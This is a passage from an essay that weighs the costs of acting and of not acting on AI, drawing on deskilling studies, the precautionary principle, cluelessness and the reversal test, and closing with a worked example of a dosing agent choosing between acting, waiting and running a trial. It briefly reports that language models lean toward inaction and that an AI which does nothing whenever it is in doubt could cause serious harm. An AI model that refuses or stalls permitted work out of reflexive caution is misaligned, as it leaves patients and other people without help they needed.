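They admit that rules usually persist even when evidence suggests they should change, which supports Dickinson's point about outdated rules. Their main recent example is the European Commission's announcement in late 2025 that it intended to revise the AI Act before the Act was fully in force. This shows that revision is possible, but it doesn't settle the matter, because there had been little time to learn how the Act worked and American political pressure apparently played a large part.

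Hirschman's optimism about perverse effects also depended on people acting repeatedly and correcting their errors. It applies to an AI law that legislators can amend after seeing poor results, and to an AI system that makes small, visible mistakes, but much less to an AI action that nobody can reverse.

### An argument about deployment: lost skills

A common warning about AI in medicine, that doctors will lose skills they already have, is a jeopardy argument. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that may become cancerous. AI tools highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Doctors would lose skill by coming to rely on the highlights and searching less carefully without them.

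Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the tool arrived to 22.4% afterwards. The study of 1,443 patients was not randomised, so changes in workload or patient mix could explain some of the fall. It is still direct evidence that the mechanism may operate.

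To judge the size, we need the benefit of using the tool. A review of 44 randomised trials, published in 2024, found that doctors detected growths in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of eight percentage points. The Polish loss was six points. If a clinic uses AI in a share a of its examinations, the average change in its detection rate is

8a − 6(1 − a)

The change in growths found is positive when a, the share of patients for whom the clinic uses the tool, is above about 43%. A clinic that uses it for most patients would find more growths than if it had never bought the tool, while one that uses it for a quarter of them would find fewer. The calculation combines results from different hospitals and treats all growths alike, although many of the extra ones that AI finds are small and may never do harm.

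The warning is sound, and it is a good reason to avoid occasional use, to have doctors practise regularly without AI, and to plan for days when the software fails and clinics must rely on doctors whose unaided skills have declined. It doesn't justify keeping the tool out of every clinic.

### An argument about regulation: stronger incumbents

Pethokoukis's *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* presents the law professor Eric Goldman's argument that the cost of complying with AI rules drives out small companies. The few companies that remain become so powerful that regulators feel pressure to intervene again, and the new rules raise costs further. This is a perversity argument if the rules are meant to limit the power of large AI companies, and a jeopardy argument if they are meant to prevent accidents, because the harm is then to competition rather than safety.

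The first step in this loop is well supported. A fixed cost of $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that within a week of the European Union's data-protection law taking effect in 2018, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European users. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. But most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, except among advertising suppliers, so the study supports a real effect but not a loop that keeps getting worse.

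Pethokoukis also compares AI with the internet, which American regulators largely left alone in the 1990s and which flourished. One success can't show how often regulatory restraint works. Even if today's rules will "unavoidably" restrict the benefits of AI, as Goldman claims, they could still produce a large net gain if they prevent enough harm.

The argument's strength depends on which companies a law covers. It has little force against SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, because small companies can't afford to build those. It would be much stronger against a law that required every developer to pay for an expensive audit. Exempting small developers meets most of Goldman's objection but creates the gap that Newsom complained about, since a cheap model may be dangerous too. A critic who raises both objections to the same bill therefore has to say which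 matters more.

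## How should the harm of not acting be counted?

Nobody can foresee all the consequences of declining to act, yet people who warn against an action often treat leaving things as they are as if it had no unknown consequences. If a hospital rejects an AI dosing system because something unexpected might go wrong, its patients will go on getting their doses from tired doctors, and a patient may die of a mistake that the system would have avoided. If all we know is that both choices have unknown effects, that is no reason to prefer either one.

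Omissions made up most of the severe errors in AI medical advice, and language models seem even more biased toward inaction than people are. An AI system that did nothing whenever it was in doubt could therefore cause a lot of harm.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the advice to guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, contains a mild version, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Other versions are much stricter. In 2002 the president of the campaign group Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that risky activities should not go ahead until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

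Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that demands years of tests protects patients from badly tested drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from people who need them. Neither requiring the tests nor waiving them is provably safe, so the principle rules out both. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives, or about $1.8 million to $40 million per life. If the cost forced small water companies to close, some people would dig wells that contained even more arsenic.

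Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, tend to trust nature over new technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A death caused by a hospital's AI system would probably make the news, while one the system could have prevented would look like any other death.

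Defenders of precaution can reply that this objection applies only to the strong version. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, an earlier statement of Sunstein's argument, distinguishes the strong version from the weak ones because it covers harms that are neither serious nor irreversible and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. Sunstein does not object to the weak versions, although he thinks they state a truism.

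The weak version gives useful guidance when only one of the options could do irreversible harm, as with the cane toads. Queensland's sugar bureau could have spent another year testing the toads and accepted another year of beetle damage, but it couldn't recapture them after the release. The weak version helps much less when both options could be disastrous. Critics of a nuclear ban, for example, would say that keeping reactors risks accidents and banning them risks worse climate change. In such cases, decision-makers have to compare the two risks.

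The history of ignored warnings can also mislead, because "inaction" means different things for a regulator and for someone about to act. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* argues that late action on asbestos, leaded petrol and other hazards led to millions of deaths worldwide. Inaction in those cases meant that governments let companies carry on, whereas precaution for an AI agent about to try something new usually means waiting. The harm from regulators' delays is therefore not a reason for AI agents to act sooner. If anything, it is a reason to stop them more quickly when harm appears.

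The agency's chapter adds that precaution matters most where much more is unknown than known, as with new technologies. Some of that ignorance results from choices about which research to fund. Over about two decades, the European Union spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and only about 3% of it went to studying their possible hazards.

### When unknown effects cancel

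The philosopher James Lenman raised a deeper version of the problem in 2000. Even a trivial act has effects that continue for centuries, and we can foresee almost none of them. If we ought to choose the act with the best consequences, we seem to have no idea which act that is.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) illustrates this with helping an old lady across the road. Stopping to help slightly delays both people, who in turn slightly delay others. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of helping the old lady. The number of people affected grows with each generation, so the effects don't fade over time.

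The good and bad effects are also very unlikely to cancel out exactly. Suppose an act has n unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the others. For large n, the average size of the total, ignoring its sign, is about

0.8 × √n

With 10,000 such effects, the total will typically be about 80 units in one direction or the other, far more than the one or two units of good we could foresee.

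However, the unforeseen effects do cancel in expectation, that is, when we weight each outcome by its probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The expected difference between the two acts therefore comes only from the foreseeable benefit of helping her, which makes helping the better choice.

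Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The rule can give contradictory answers. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the rule gives a 50% chance of red when the options are "red" and "not red", but 10% when they are ten colours including red. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted rule fails but thinks some restricted form must be right, since we rely on similar reasoning when we call a coin toss or interpret a medical trial. Helping and not helping are matching possibilities in a way that "red" and "not red" aren't.

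Her argument doesn't cover what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to expect large indirect benefits and different specific reasons to expect large indirect harms, with no clear way to weigh them. For example, charities that hand out mosquito nets save children's lives. This probably affects the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Foreign aid may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

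A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose an act has a direct benefit of 1, and its indirect effects are worth either +3, with probability p, or −3. Its expected value is

1 + 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 2

which is positive only if p is more than one third. If the evidence allows any value of p from 20% to 60%, the expected value could be anywhere from −0.8 to +1.6.

Greaves considers three rules for someone whose evidence supports a range of probabilities like this. A permissive rule allows both acting and abstaining, because neither is worse on every probability in the range. A strict rule allows neither, because each is worse on some probability. Under a third, there is no fact about which option is permissible. Greaves tentatively prefers this third rule because it best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. She also notes that choosing a job or setting taxes involves the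 same kind of uncertainty, yet most people do these things without despair. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to her paper, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she allows.

If we can name a mechanism, such as native animals trying to eat the toads, we have a specific reason to expect harm from one option, and that harm doesn't cancel out as purely unknown effects do. There can also be a general reason to expect one option to be worse. For example, most random changes to a working engine would damage it, even if nobody could predict which part would fail.

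### The reversal test

People also tend to favour existing arrangements because they exist. In one study, researchers offered two groups of Californian electricity customers the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with very reliable electricity chose to keep what they had, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% preferred their own less reliable service, and 6% wanted to pay more for the better one.

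In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that reducing it would also be bad, they should explain why the present amount is the best. Most amounts aren't the best one, so without an explanation we should suspect bias.

Their main example is human intelligence. Some critics say that a safe way to raise everyone's intelligence would have bad results overall, for instance by making people bored or more competitive. Few of those critics would want to lower intelligence, so they need a reason to think the current level is best.

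A hospital could apply the test to its dosing system. Suppose the system sets doses for 30% of patients, and a doctor objects to raising the share to 40%. If she also objects to cutting it to 20%, she should explain why 30% is better than either. She may have a good reason. For example, the other 70% may have complicated conditions that the system handles badly.

The best general defence of the status quo is that an existing system has passed tests that a proposed change has not. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body, because people with badly sized hearts were less likely to survive and have children. The same reasoning applies to customs and medical practices. If doctors have used a dosing rule on thousands of patients without a serious injury, it has a record that no new rule can match, however well the new rule performs in a simulation.

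Bostrom and Ord list four limits to this defence. Conditions may have changed since the tests, as they have for our taste for sugar, which helped when food was scarce. The drawbacks that once ruled out an improvement may no longer matter. For example, a larger brain needs more food, which is now easy to get. Trial and error may never have found the better option. Survival may also have depended on something other than what we value, since evolution favours reproduction rather than happiness. A hospital's habits can likewise last because they suit its staff or its budget.

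The drawbacks of making a change can also outweigh its benefits even if the new state would be better. Bostrom and Ord separate the two with a thought experiment. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors offset this with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become cleverer than they were at first. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. This suggests that higher intelligence would be an improvement, and that people who objected to raising it were objecting to the change itself.

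The reversal test works better for adjusting an existing quantity than for introducing something new. Queensland had no cane toads before 1935, so there was no number to reduce. Many new AI actions are likewise a choice between doing something and not doing it, with no amount to increase or decrease. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is also less decisive for very large changes. In such cases the record of the existing system deserves more weight, although it is still only one side of the comparison.

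### How often is precaution needless?

If precautions nearly always turned out to be justified, an AI agent would have good reason to be cautious by habit. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a European study, found only four real false alarms among 88 alleged ones. This seems to support the premise, but the result depends heavily on the criteria. The study counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", or a probability of 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

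| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the alleged risk | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms led to mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, slow approval of food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it did so by a process that doesn't apply to people.

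Of the 88 alleged false alarms in the sample, four (4.5%) were confirmed as false alarms. This isn't the rate at which precautions prove needless, because the sample includes only alleged false alarms, most of them from four critics' works. Finding that rate would require a list of all precautionary regulations, including those that nobody complained about. Even within the sample, the share could rise to 41% if all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be false alarms.

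The criteria also leave out rules that cost far too much for the harm they prevent. Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, regardless of what the controls cost. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their sample is good evidence that critics often call a real or unresolved danger a false alarm. It doesn't support their claim that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers, because they didn't count both in the same set of decisions.

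A low rate of false alarms isn't necessarily a good sign anyway. If a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above

C ÷ L

If a loss would be 100 times the cost of preventing it, the precaution is worth taking for any risk above 1%. A regulator who faced many separate 2% risks of this kind should guard against them all, even though about 98 out of 100 precautions would look needless afterwards, so a regulator with very few false alarms may be waiting too long to act.

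The swine flu case shows how hard it can be to judge a precaution. A new flu strain resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at an American base. The government planned to vaccinate 200 million people but stopped after 40 million because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. No pandemic occurred, but by the time the program stopped, doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths, and it was more common among vaccinated people than others.

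One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials rejected this because they feared people would die before the vaccine reached them. In the 1957 pandemic, massive outbreaks began when health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses. Hansen and Tickner think that, given what scientists knew in 1976, vaccinating everyone was not obviously a mistake.

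### Act, wait or try it first

An AI agent may face a similar choice. Suppose it sets antibiotic doses for a network of hospitals and has developed a new dosing rule. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the rule is harmful, and otherwise expects it to be an improvement. It can use the rule everywhere now, keep the old rule, or first try the new one on 1% of patients for a few weeks. The numbers below are invented and show the change in serious injuries over the next year compared with keeping the old rule.

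- A good rule prevents 100 injuries if every hospital uses it now.
- A harmful rule causes 600 injuries before doctors notice and withdraw it.
- The trial delays a good rule, so the rule prevents only 90 injuries. The trial also wrongly rejects 10% of good rules.
- If the rule is harmful, the trial injures six patients. It catches 80% of harmful rules, and the others go on to cause the full 600 injuries.

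The expected number of injuries prevented is then:

act now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30

do nothing: 0

trial first: 0.9 × 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × (6 + 0.2 × 600) ≈ 60

The trial is twice as good as acting now, because it avoids most of the harm and loses fairly little to delay. A strong precautionary principle would forbid the trial, since the agent can't show that it is safe. But doing nothing scores zero only because the old rule is the baseline. If the old rule injures 500 patients a year, those injuries continue when the agent does nothing.

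With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should act now if the chance that the rule is harmful is below about 4%, do nothing if it is above about 39%, and run the trial if it is in between.

The agent may also be wrong about the chance of harm. Suppose it estimates 3% and skips the trial, but a better estimate would have been 10%. Skipping the trial then adds about 30 expected injuries. If the chance really is 3%, running the trial adds only about four. An agent that doubts its own estimate should therefore usually run the trial, even when acting now looks slightly better.

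The table shows how the answer changes if delay is more costly or the harm is irreversible.

| Situation | Act now | Do nothing | Trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | +30 | 0 | +60 |
| An outbreak makes delay costly | +30 | 0 | +20 |
| Harm is irreversible, but the trial contains it | −510 | 0 | −48 |
| Harm is irreversible, and the trial can't contain it | −510 | 0 | −527 |

In the second row, an infection is spreading quickly, and most of the injuries that a good rule could prevent would happen in the first few weeks. Waiting for the trial would allow 60 of the 100 preventable injuries, so acting now is better. With these numbers, that is true whenever the delay would allow more than about 47 injuries. The agent should still watch the first patients closely, because it can learn from them while it treats the rest.

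In the last two rows, a harmful rule produces resistant bacteria that nobody can eliminate and causes 6,000 injuries instead of 600. If the agent can isolate the trial ward, the trial is much better than acting now but still slightly worse than doing nothing, because it fails to detect one harmful rule in five. If the bacteria can escape from the ward, a small trial does the same damage as using the rule everywhere. Releasing 100 toads as a test would have been an uncontained trial like this.

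Even when harm is irreversible, the agent may have a better option than doing nothing indefinitely. Suppose it can contain the bacteria and run a longer trial that catches 95% of harmful rules. If the trial injures 12 patients when the rule is harmful, and the extra delay reduces the injuries a good rule prevents to 80, the trial has an expected value of about +34. The agent should then keep the old rule while it sets up the longer trial.
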